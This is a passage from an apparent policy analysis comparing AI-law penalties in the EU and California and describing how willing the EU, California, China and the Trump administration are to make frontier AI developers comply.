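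A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU up to $1.5 billion for a serious breach, but California only up to $1 million, or about ten minutes of revenue. California's fine can matter only through the publicity and lawsuits that come with it. No frontier developer appears to have paid a penalty under any of these AI laws, so even the EU's larger fine is untested as a deterrent.

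States' willingness to make developers comply varies as much within countries as between them. The EU is willing but hosts almost none of the companies. California hosts most of the American ones and has passed a law, though Governor Newsom chose a weaker one than the legislature first sent him. The Chinese government routinely gives its developers orders, but so far mainly for political control and national advantage. The Trump administration would rather reach an agreement with the industry than regulate it. But Republicans are divided, since Senators Hawley and Marshall were among the first to demand documents from OpenAI. If another accident does more damage than the one at Hugging Face, the president's own party may want the law his administration has resisted.
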